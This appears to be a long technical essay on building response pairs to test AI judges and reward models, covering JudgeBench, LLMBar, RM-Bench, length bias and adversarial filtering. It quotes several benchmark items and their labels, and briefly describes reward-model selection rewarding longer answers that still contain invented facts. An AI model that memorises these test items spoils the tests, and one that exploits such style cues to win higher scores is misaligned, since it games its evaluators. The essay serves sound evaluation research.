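# Building hard response pairs that separate substance from style in tests of AI judges

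## What a judge test item is and how style gets mistaken for substance

Developers of language models have to compare far more free-text responses than people can read, so they now give much of that work to other language models. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. A *reward model* gives each response its own numerical score, and the response with the higher score counts as preferred. Developers use judges mostly to rank models. They use reward models mostly in training, where a model learns to write responses that score higher, and in selection, where a system writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

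A fault in either instrument affects whatever depends on it. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human preferences and used it to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model. The average response grew from about 278 characters to about 570. Human raters tended to favor longer responses, but the researchers still saw invented facts in them and could not tell whether training on preferences had made their models more faithful or more knowledgeable.

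Judges and reward models therefore need tests of their own. The basic test item is a *response pair*, which consists of one prompt and two responses. Each pair has a *gold label*, the benchmark's record of which response is better. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the verdict matches that label. For a reward model R, a prompt x, a better response y_c and a worse response y_r, the verdict is correct when R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r), regardless of the size of the margin. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

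*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. In the correct response, the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong response is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". One reward model gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response, which added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics but did not correct the error.

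### Substance and style

*Substance* is whatever the gold label should depend on, such as a correct answer or compliance with the instruction. *Style* is any feature of presentation that should not affect the label, such as length, formatting or tone. In the cat example, the judge preferred the longer answer to the correct one only because of its style.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge should first check whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct. The judge should consider which style better suits human taste only when both responses pass these checks. In the paper's example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The response "1+1=2" is true, but it should lose to "Barcelona", which is false but attempts an answer. Both should lose to "Madrid", which answers the question correctly.

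The JudgeBench order is a proposal about what judges should do, and earlier data collection did not follow it. The guidelines that Dubois and colleagues gave their raters listed helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and the rater's own aesthetics, without ranking them, and left the final choice to personal preference. Those guidelines allowed a rater to choose a well-written false answer over a clumsy true one, which the JudgeBench order counts as an error.

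Length is the hardest case, because a longer response may also contain more substance. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the higher win rates of longer responses to the greater amount of information in them. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for long pieces of writing, treats detail as a merit. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of medical questions and about three places better on six-turn conversations. The comparison holds the question and the judge fixed and accounts for presentation order and the *generator* (the model that wrote the response), but it does not show whether the judges rewarded padding or additional clinical content.

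Clarity raises a similar problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines verbosity bias as favouring longer responses even when they are less clear, less accurate or of lower quality than shorter ones, which treats clarity as part of quality. Sometimes the prompt determines whether a feature is style or substance. MT-Bench, the paper's set of 80 two-turn prompts, includes a request to explain an economic topic again as if to a five-year-old, and another to begin every sentence with the letter A. Simple wording is substance under the first request, but might be a matter of taste if the reader were an economist. Formatting is usually harder to count as substance. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a bias towards style in judges could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown, the markup that produces headings and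 bullet points.

I do not think any general definition removes these cases, but a benchmark does not need one if it uses only prompts where the substance is clear, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

### Why older tests confounded the two

Older tests took their labels from human preference, and raters often disagreed. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, where chance agreement would be 50%. On LLMBar, the benchmark the paper introduces, one response in each pair is objectively better, and experts agreed 94% of the time.

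The 66% and 63% figures have different baselines. The 66% is the rate at which one held-out rater matched the majority vote of three others, and since raters had to choose a side, 50% is a fair baseline. The 63% includes ties, and Zheng and colleagues put chance agreement for that count at 33%. Without ties, their raters agreed 81% of the time, against 50% by chance. The MT-Bench labels are therefore less noisy than one might think from the 63%, though leaving out ties also leaves out many of the close calls. In AlpacaFarm, some pairs differed only in punctuation, and about 18% of the recorded preferences were for a response that was only "slightly better". The researchers treated those as full preferences in training.

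Noise alone would lower every judge's score without favouring a judge that follows style. The raters in AlpacaFarm, however, also favoured certain styles, preferring the longer output 62% of the time and the output with a list 69% of the time. Some of those longer outputs were no doubt better, but a judge with the same preferences will agree with such labels more often whether or not it has checked anything. Tan and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as questions get harder, because a rater who cannot verify a proof in the time available may choose the answer that looks more plausible or is longer.

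The choice of generators added a second link between style and the label. An easy way to get a better and a worse response is to take one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, has a subset of 100 prompts in which the better response comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from Alpaca 7B. Their win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of chat models, were 97.70% and 26.46%. People checked these items by hand, so the labels are probably sound. But the two models differ in nearly every aspect of style, and a reward model that has learned to recognise a strong model's style can get the pairs right without checking for errors. Liu and colleagues raise this objection. Tan and colleagues add that a weak model's mistakes may be too easy to spot, and that judges tend to favour responses they wrote themselves.

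RewardBench partly addresses this problem in another subset, of 95 prompts, by using two models with similar average response length and a large gap in measured performance. This balances length on average but not within each pair, and it doesn't control for formatting or tone. The practice of drawing better and worse responses from different models has also continued since the early benchmarks. In *Long-form RewardBench*, a large share of the better responses come from proprietary models, most of the worse ones come from smaller models, and short texts are more common among the worse responses.

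A test is also easier when the models that wrote the responses differ widely in strength. MT-Bench drew its responses from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human raters about 70% of the time when the two models in a pair were close in strength and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. Unevenly matched pairs can therefore raise a judge's average agreement considerably.

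In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench and found that MT-Bench separated them far less. Agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench ranged only from 79% to 85%. On JudgeBench, where each pair has one correct and one incorrect response, accuracy ranged from 65% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less than one point apart on MT-Bench and 30 points apart on JudgeBench. Style may not explain all of this difference, since JudgeBench also has much harder questions.

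### A judge that only measures length

Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and the correct response is the longer one in 80 of them. A judge that always picks the longer response, without reading either, scores 80%. A judge that ignores length and detects the correct response 80% of the time also scores 80%, so we can't tell the two apart by their scores.

The table also includes two more tests and a mixed judge. This judge decides by length in a random half of the pairs and checks correctness in the other half, where it is right 80% of the time.

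| Test | Length-only judge | Correctness judge | Mixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response longer in 80% of pairs | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct response longer in 50% of pairs | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong response always longer | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The general rule is short. Let p be the share of pairs in which the correct response is longer, a the judge's accuracy when it checks content, and w the share of pairs it decides by length. Then

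score = w·p + (1 − w)·a.

When p and a are both 0.8, w drops out, and the score is 80% for any mixture of reading and measuring.

A length-balanced test exposes the length-only judge but not the mixed one, because 65% could equally come from an honest judge that detects correctness 65% of the time. Two tests with different values of p resolve this. The difference between the scores is w times the difference in p, whatever a may be. For the mixed judge the score falls by 25 points when p falls by 50 points, so w is one half. (This assumes that errors are equally hard to find in both tests, which the builder has to arrange.)

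If the wrong response in a test is always longer, a judge can score 100% by always picking the shorter one. A low score is still informative, but a high score needs to be checked with pairs in which the wrong response is shorter.

Splitting the results of the original test by whether the correct response is longer or shorter also helps tell the two judges apart. The length-only judge gets all 80 pairs right where the correct response is longer and all 20 wrong where it is shorter, while the correctness judge gets about 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 right. Twenty pairs are enough to detect a judge that relies only on length, but too few to measure a mild preference for longer responses.

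Real benchmarks vary a great deal in p. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, among pairs whose responses differ noticeably in length, the better one is longer in 49.9% of 1,135 pairs from RewardBench and 49.7% of 181 from JudgeBench, so a judge that used only length would score about 50% on either group. GPT-6 scored 90.7% on the RewardBench pairs where the worse response was less than half as long as the better one, and 91.7% where it was at least twice as long. The breakdown is exploratory and has no error bars, but it gives no sign that GPT-6 just picks the longer response. Length is also only one *cue*, a surface feature that predicts the gold label without any check of substance, and pairs balanced on length can still differ in formatting or tone.

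The size of the length preference is also unsettled. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between difference in length and verdict for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, and suggest that the problem has shrunk since 2023. They tested only one set of judging instructions and limit their claim to it, and the medical results above suggest the opposite.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case. It paired outputs generated at different levels of quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, so always picking the longer output would have scored 99.3%. Human annotators chose the better output in 66.9% of pairs. The researchers then generated new outputs to reverse which one in a pair was longer, and had returning annotators judge the pairs again. They concluded that even this could not isolate length bias, since a longer output may contain more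 useful analysis and writing to a word count may change the quality in other ways.

Breaking the link between style and substance therefore takes more control over how the responses are produced, and researchers have several ways to get it. JudgeBench draws right and wrong answers to the same question from one model, so that both share that model's habits. In most of LLMBar, the wrong response looks more attractive than the right one, so a judge that relies on style would favor the wrong one. A test builder can also add a single defect to a good response and leave the rest unchanged, so that the edited version is known to be worse. RM-Bench writes both correct and incorrect content in several styles and compares every combination. A pair can also keep the content fixed and vary only the presentation. Neither response is then better, so a judge that consistently prefers one presentation, whatever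 the order, is responding to style.

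## Sampling right and wrong answers from one model

A language model that answers the same hard question several times will often be right on some attempts and wrong on others, in much the same style each time. If a program can check which attempts are right, a right and a wrong answer can be paired with a known gold label, and a judge can't find the better response by recognising a stronger model's style. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from such pairs. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so the pairs should be hard to judge.

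### From exam questions to response pairs

The method needs questions that come with a *checker*, a program that tests whether a response is correct, for instance by matching its final answer or running unit tests on its code. MMLU-Pro, the largest of the three sources for JudgeBench, contains 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. LiveBench supplies logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and its maintainers add new questions every month so that models are less likely to have been trained on them. LiveCodeBench has more than 300 problems from programming contests.

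GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, then wrote k responses to each question. On MMLU-Pro it wrote 7,000 responses to 1,400 questions, so k was 5. After the checker had marked them, the researchers dropped every question on which all the responses were right or all were wrong. Each remaining question had at least one of each, and they paired a right response with a wrong one. (RM-Bench samples its mathematics and code pairs in a similar way.)

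Tan and colleagues take the right and wrong answers from the same model. Taking them from two different models would give equally sound labels, but it can cause the problems described earlier: errors that are too easy to spot, differences in style, and judges that favour their own writing. Using a single generator keeps ability and style the same in both responses. If the judge is also the generator, it wrote both responses, so a preference for its own writing gives neither one an advantage.

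Automatic checking could mark a correct answer wrong because of its formatting. The instructions for MMLU-Pro asked the model to end by repeating its chosen letter five times, and the checker searched for that string. On a question about jaw muscles, GPT-4o reasoned to the correct option, I, but then wrote "IIIIi", so the checker marked the response wrong. A pair built on that response would have had two correct answers and a false label, and a judge could have matched the label just by noticing the malformed last line.

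To catch such cases, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, the question, the response and the correct option, and asked whether the response had selected that option. They discarded every response on which the two checks disagreed, and found on inspection that the disagreements came from formatting. The checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's 7,000 responses, which leaves about 160 disagreements. A single malformed response can make a question that GPT-4o always answers correctly appear to yield a pair. Only 347 of the 1,400 questions produced a usable mixture of right and wrong responses, so 160 false failures could have contaminated a large part of the set.

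### How many questions survive

Let p now stand for the generator's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and suppose that its k attempts are independent. All of them are right with probability p^k, and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The question survives in every other case, so

chance of survival = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

With five attempts and p = 0.5, the probability is 1 − 1/32 − 1/32, or about 94%. With p = 0.95, it is 1 − 0.774 − 0.0000003, or about 23%. The formula is symmetrical, so a question the model gets right 5% of the time is kept as often as one it gets right 95% of the time.

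| Success rate p | Survival with k = 5 | Survival with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 41% | 88% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 5% | 18% |

Of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 347 (25%) survived. The same procedure with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator left 233 questions, or 17%. If GPT-4o had the same success rate p on every question, a 25% survival rate would imply a p of about 0.94 or 0.06. Real questions vary in difficulty, and because the formula is concave in p, a mixture of easy and hard questions yields fewer pairs than a uniform set with the same average success rate. Most of the sampled questions were probably either easy for GPT-4o or too hard for it.

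Drawing more responses recovers some of the lost questions, but a judge of the same ability should find these easier because it would normally know the answers. With p = 0.95 and k = 5, nine in ten of the surviving questions have four right responses and one wrong one, so the wrong response is already an unusual slip. A larger k adds questions on which slips are even rarer.

When the model rarely answers a question correctly, a right answer may be luck. Under the MMLU-Pro instructions, the model had to take its best guess if it could not determine the answer. If it guesses at random among ten options, p is 0.1, and the question is kept 41% of the time. Such a question is nearly twice as likely to enter the benchmark as one that the model answers correctly 95% of the time. The pair's label is still accurate about the final letter, but the reasoning in the "right" response may be no better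 than in the wrong one.

### The 350 pairs and the scores on them

The finished set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The knowledge pairs are a random sample of 11 from each MMLU-Pro discipline. To check whether such a small set gives a stable ranking, Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge part to 770 pairs and tested six models on both versions. The ranking did not change, but individual scores moved by up to about four points, so small differences between judges on JudgeBench mean little.

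In the results from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o did poorly, scoring 50.9% with a prompt that forbade any explanation and 56.6% with a prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models. The Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before it evaluates the two responses. Both scores are better than guessing afresh each time, which would get about 25% because the paper counts a verdict as correct only if it stays the same when the two responses are swapped. With the Arena-Hard prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku scored 33.1%.

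Models trained to reason at length before answering were well ahead. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and its o3-mini scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to high thus added about ten points. At high effort, o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, where longer reasoning helps less if the model lacks the relevant fact.

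Five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of them was built on an 8-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues conclude that a specialised verifier trained from a weak model can judge a stronger one. The comparison somewhat favours the reward models because they score each response separately, so order cannot affect their results, whereas a judge loses credit whenever swapping the order produces a contradictory verdict.

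These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on 154 held-out JudgeBench pairs. Kimi-K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 93.5%, judging four more pairs correctly than the far smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 90.9%. Size also predicted scores poorly among the lower-scoring judges. Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 81.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.7 trillion, scored 71.4%.

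The 93.5% is not directly comparable with o3-mini's 80.9%, because Cao and colleagues showed each pair in one order only, which is more lenient, and drew their test pairs from a pool of 617 rather than the original 350. Other recent work also finds high scores. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) combined the pairs generated by GPT-4o and by Claude into a set of 620. Qwen3.5-35B, asked only to score responses from 1 to 10, agreed with the labels 87.4% of the time, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did so 75.8% of the time.

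He and colleagues tested whether judges do better when they weigh explicit criteria and combine the result with an overall score. The method raised the smaller gpt-oss-20b from 69.8% to 77.6% but did not help Qwen3.5-35B. In the study by Norman and colleagues described earlier, the best judges scored as high as 96%. JudgeBench still separates weak judges from strong ones, but the best judges have little room to improve on it, and less than their scores suggest if some of the remaining "errors" are faults in the labels.

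### Judging one's own mistakes

The generator is, by design, unreliable on the surviving questions. This should make the pairs unusually hard for that model to judge, and Tan and colleagues tested this with the 270 pairs they built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

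Claude scored almost 20 points lower on its own pairs and fell behind GPT-4o, which had the highest score on that set. GPT-4o did slightly better on its own pairs than on Claude's. The researchers think Claude's pairs were harder for every judge because Claude was the stronger reasoner. Other models also scored lower on them.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. If each model loses b points on its own pairs, and Claude's pairs are d points harder for every judge, then moving from GPT-4o's pairs to Claude's lowers Claude's score by d + b and GPT-4o's by d − b. These drops are 19.5 and 2.7 points, so b is about 8 and d is about 11. The estimate assumes that the penalty is the same for both models, and it uses only four scores. The different mix of subjects in the two sets does not explain the result, since adjusting for it would lower either judge's score on GPT-4o's pairs by little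 more than a point.

A penalty of that size can reorder a ranking, as it did here. The pairs can still be used to compare models other than the generator, as long as none is a close relative that finds the same questions difficult. (The JudgeBench experiments do not test relatives.) A builder who wants to rank the generator too needs to add at least one set of pairs from a different model and report the scores on each set separately.

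### Solving and judging

Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions as well as judge the response pairs. Overall, the scores on the two tasks were close, even though judging only required choosing between two candidates. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The scores differed widely in mathematics and coding, but in opposite directions, so the differences don't show in the averages.

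| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

All four models were better at judging mathematics answers than at solving the problems, and the reverse was true for coding. The individual figures are imprecise because there were only 56 mathematics questions and 42 coding questions, but the pattern was the same for every model. The researchers infer that logical errors in mathematics are easier to identify and that code is harder to evaluate.

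Another explanation fits the numbers at least as well. A mathematics response usually ends in a short answer, so a judge that has solved the problem can pick the response with the same answer, and otherwise it can guess. If it solves a share s of the problems and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy in a single order is s + (1 − s)/2. This predicts 79% for GPT-4o, which solved 58.9% of the problems, and 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four judges scored below their predicted accuracy. If the judge guesses anew each time, the swap rule lowers the prediction, to 69% for GPT-4o. The mathematics scores therefore give little reason to think that the judges found errors in the responses' working.

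A judge can't use this shortcut with code, because two correct programs can look quite different, and a program that fails on an unusual input can look nearly identical to a correct one. Even a judge that has written a working program of its own still has to find the fault in the program it is judging.

The effect of the prompt also fits this explanation. When GPT-4o had to write its own answer first, its score rose by about nine points in mathematics and six in both knowledge and reasoning, but in coding it got one fewer pair right. The prompt also lets the judge explain itself, which could account for some of the gain, but scores rose only in subjects where a final answer can be matched.

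### What the pairs leave untested

A judge can therefore do well on many of these pairs without reading the reasoning in either response. The JudgeBench experiments offer some support for this. Two older judges, PandaLM and JudgeLM, could take in only 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers shortened the longer responses. Removing the beginning, which kept the final answer but lost the early reasoning, worked better than removing the end. Both judges performed poorly, so this is weak evidence about good ones.

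Stronger judges can score well without writing out a solution. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges that decide without any written reasoning scored between 81.1% and 84.6% on GPT-4o's pairs. They may have recognised flawed arguments, or they may have known or computed the answers. Accuracy on JudgeBench cannot show which.

A judge that solves the problem itself and matches the final answer is good enough for picking the solution with the correct result from several attempts. It is much less useful for marking proofs or explaining where a student went wrong. In training, a judge that rewards the right final answer regardless of the steps will also reward correct guesses.

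The labels have the same limitation. The checker tests only the final answer, and GPT-4o-mini's second check tests only whether the response selected the correct option, so neither examines the steps. A response can reach the right answer through two errors that cancel out, or by eliminating some options for bad reasons and then guessing well. A careful judge that compared only the quality of the arguments might prefer the other response, and JudgeBench would count that as a mistake. Experts could read the right responses and remove those with faulty reasoning, but this would give up much of the saving from automatic labels. Another remedy is to use problems whose answers are almost impossible to guess, which favours open-ended mathematics over multiple choice.

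Using one generator also does not guarantee that length is unrelated to correctness. In JudgeBench, the right responses average 562.29 tokens and the wrong ones 561.16. Tan and colleagues take this as proof that the construction avoids length bias, but right answers could still be longer in one subject and shorter in another. The pair-by-pair comparison in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, described earlier, is more convincing because the longer response was the better one about half the time.

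Other sets with labels based on correctness are less balanced. For PPE Best-of-K, one of the 17 collections that Cao and colleagues analysed, choosing the more verbose response agreed with the label only 27% of the time, and choosing the more concise one agreed 78% of the time. These figures rely on judges' own comparisons of verbosity and leave out pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the order of the responses changed. Even so, a judge that simply preferred brevity would look competent on those pairs. One plausible cause is that a model that can't find the answer keeps trying one approach after another. A model might also hedge more or correct itself more often when it is wrong, and an average token count would not show those differences.

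Even without these cues, matched pairs show little about how a judge behaves when style and substance conflict. A judge that is easily swayed by headings and confident phrasing may still do well on JudgeBench, because both responses have the same amount of each. The method also works only for questions with a checker, so it doesn't directly test how well a judge evaluates essays or advice.

### How the pairs age

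Pairs from one model also become dated as models improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in training. Like JudgeBench, it paired a right and a wrong response from a single generator. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and each generator answered every question 20 times. The researchers divided the generators into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems per attempt, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%.

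They trained three models as judges, each with three training methods, and tested them on questions absent from the training data. On the mathematics problems, all nine judges trained on the weaker group's responses were less accurate on the stronger group's pairs than on the weaker group's, by between 0.9 and 6.2 points. Some of that loss could arise because stronger models produce harder pairs, as Claude did in JudgeBench. A second comparison removes this explanation by testing judges on the same strong pairs. Judges trained on the stronger group's responses were between 0.3 and 7.6 points more accurate on them than judges trained on the weaker group's. Training on the stronger group's responses transferred better to the weaker group's pairs, where those judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on the weaker group's responses.

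The experiment concerns training data, but it also matters for tests, because a judge's accuracy on the mistakes of a 2024 model may overstate its accuracy on the mistakes of the models it now has to judge. This concern applies to the JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o. LiveBench's monthly updates reduced the chance that a model had seen their questions before the pairs were made, but the pairs do not change, so a newer judge may have seen both the questions and their answers in training.

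The obvious remedy is to run the same pipeline with a newer generator, but this may require many responses per pair. By the survival formula, if the new model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, five attempts produce a usable pair only 5% of the time, so a builder would need about 20 such questions, and 100 responses, for each pair. Harder questions are a better source, but a program must still be able to check their answers.

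## Wrong responses written to look better than the right one

LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, tests the case that JudgeBench leaves out, where the worse response is more attractive. Its adversarial set has 319 pairs. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other is a *distractor*, a worse response that looks at least as good. Another 100 pairs, the natural set, come from older preference data, which the researchers filtered and edited until one response in each pair was objectively better. People check the labels, so the prompts can be open-ended requests that no program could grade.

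### Four sources of distractors

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | The answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, prompted to write something that only seems helpful |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers |

The Neighbor pairs start from an instruction I in a dataset D. A program searches D for a neighbouring instruction I′:

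I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε.

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two instructions (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), and ε is an upper limit on that similarity. Suppose the limit is 0.9 and three other instructions have similarities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3 to I. The program skips the first because it is probably a rewording of I, so an answer to it would also be right for I. It picks the second because an answer to the third would be so far off topic that few judges would choose it.

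A weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, then answers I. The answer to I′ comes from the dataset and has a stronger author, an OpenAI model in two of the three datasets and a person in the third. The weak model writes the right response here, unlike in RewardBench's GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca pairs, so a judge that merely recognises good writing will tend to choose the wrong one.

In the paper's worked example, I is "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." The search returned "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" as I′. LLaMA-7B incorrectly answered I with "144", which the researchers corrected to "96" by hand. The distractor is a short explanation that ends with the correct formula, 6s², but never applies it to a side length of 4, so the bare "96" is better.

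For GPTInst, GPT-4 is prompted to write an instruction I′ whose correct answer would resemble the correct answer to I but would not be correct for I. ChatGPT then answers I′. GPT-4 usually just replaced a phrase with a related one, so these pairs are less varied than the Neighbor pairs. For example, it turned a question about starting a conversation with a stranger into one about ending it politely. Sometimes the change was so small that a good answer to either question would largely answer the other. In one such pair, the original question was why we feel remorse over actions we see as immoral, and GPT-4's version was why we feel guilt over behaviour we believe is unethical.

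Another GPTInst item asks what "smaller fish to fry" means. The response labelled better says it means doing smaller tasks first, while the other explains "bigger fish to fry" instead. Only "bigger fish to fry" is an established idiom, so a user who had misremembered it might well prefer the second response. The label is right if the judge must take the instruction literally, but it is less objective than the label for the cube item.

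GPTOut skips the second instruction and prompts GPT-4 directly for a response that looks correct but isn't helpful. Most of GPT-4's attempts were either correct or obviously bad, such as an explanation of why 4/16 equals 1/4 in which the number 4 plays hide and seek. In one pair that was kept, the user asks for a nickname, and the distractor offers "Nickname". The better response first asks for an interesting fact about the user.

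The researchers wrote the Manual pairs after seeing what worked in the other three subsets. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right response says that there was an independence referendum, while the distractor describes the region's language, economy and politics at length but leaves out the referendum.

### Keeping only the pairs that fool a judge

Many candidates were still too easy, so the researchers used *adversarial filtering*, which keeps only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. They ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate, with the responses in both orders, to get eight votes. They dropped the candidate if at least five votes were for the right response, but kept it if the votes split four–four. Judges that always pick the first response would produce that split, so some pairs may have survived because ChatGPT chose by position,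 not because the wrong response looked better.

The filter keeps pairs where the judge disagrees with the label, so it also concentrates labeling errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs are mislabeled, and a judge picks the truly better response 70% of the time. The filter keeps 285 of the 950 correctly labeled pairs, where the judge was wrong, and 35 of the 50 mislabeled ones, where the judge was right. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 11%, so the researchers had to read and correct the surviving pairs, as they did with the cube.

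Filtering also distorts comparisons between judges. Suppose ChatGPT judges 60 of 100 candidate pairs correctly and the filter keeps the other 40. If ChatGPT repeats its verdicts, it will score 0% on the finished set. Suppose a second judge also gets 60 of the 100 right. If its errors are unrelated to ChatGPT's, it should get about 24 of the remaining 40 right, or 60%. But if 30 of its 40 errors fall on those pairs, it will get only 10 right and score 25%.

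The filter therefore penalises ChatGPT most, along with any model that makes the same mistakes, perhaps because it learned from similar data or from ChatGPT's outputs. Zeng and colleagues warn that the set is harder for judges based on ChatGPT, but do not estimate by how much. A fairer filter would use several unrelated models, or a model that the builder does not intend to rank.

GPTOut might have the opposite problem, since GPT-4 wrote its distractors and may be better at recognising them. The scores show little sign of this. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 beat Google's PaLM 2 by 14 points on GPTOut and by 10 to 13 points on the other three subsets, but GPTOut's 47 pairs are too few to rule out a small advantage.

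### The 2023 results

Two experts who had not curated the pairs agreed with each other on 57 of 60 sampled adversarial items (95%). The AI judges did much worse. The table gives their accuracy averaged over the four subsets, with each pair shown in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Plain prompt | With rules | With rules and brief reasoning | With rules, metrics and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
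| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 80.8% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7% | 65.2% | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.6% | 37.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| ChatGPT | 32.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 38.9% |

The rules tell the judge to give priority to whether a response follows the instruction, and to penalise responses that contain more or less than it asks for. In the last column, before comparing the two responses, the judge also writes up to three questions that a good response to that instruction should satisfy (the metrics), and then its own answer to the instruction (the reference).

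Two reward models from AlpacaFarm, one trained on language models' preferences and the other on human preferences, scored 31.1% and 38.0% respectively. On the natural set they scored 68% and 70%, and Llama 2 scored 77% with a plain prompt. All three were above chance there, so none of them picks worse responses in general.

ChatGPT's low score could be largely the work of the filter, but Llama 2 and the reward model trained on human preferences are better evidence that the distractors attract judges. The filter can't push a better-than-chance judge below 50% unless its errors overlap with ChatGPT's. The pairs exploit a weakness for polished writing, which would explain that overlap. The subsets also differ in the way this explanation predicts. The reward model trained on human preferences scored between 30% and 38% on Neighbor, GPTInst and Manual but 51% on GPTOut, where the distractor is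 not always the more impressive response. ("Nickname" is hardly polished.)

Asking for a brief explanation before the verdict lowered GPT-4's score from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that the explanations were often even more biased toward the superficially better response. PaLM 2 also did worse, but ChatGPT and Llama 2 gained two or three points.

### Later judges

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on the adversarial set. It scored 79.0%, no better than GPT-4 with the rules a year earlier. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained judges from Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The larger judge scored 55.0% after training on a collection of earlier verdicts, and only 57.1% after further training on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models.

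The method Xu and colleagues propose uses the same votes but estimates, from the model's internal activations, how likely each verdict is to be correct. Training then puts more weight on errors among the least reliable verdicts and revisits cases where the estimate was wrong. This made the judge better at resisting distractors, raising its score to 70.2%, but lowered its accuracy on safety questions in another benchmark, RewardBench 2, from 81% to 57%. The judge had problems on questions where the better response was a refusal.

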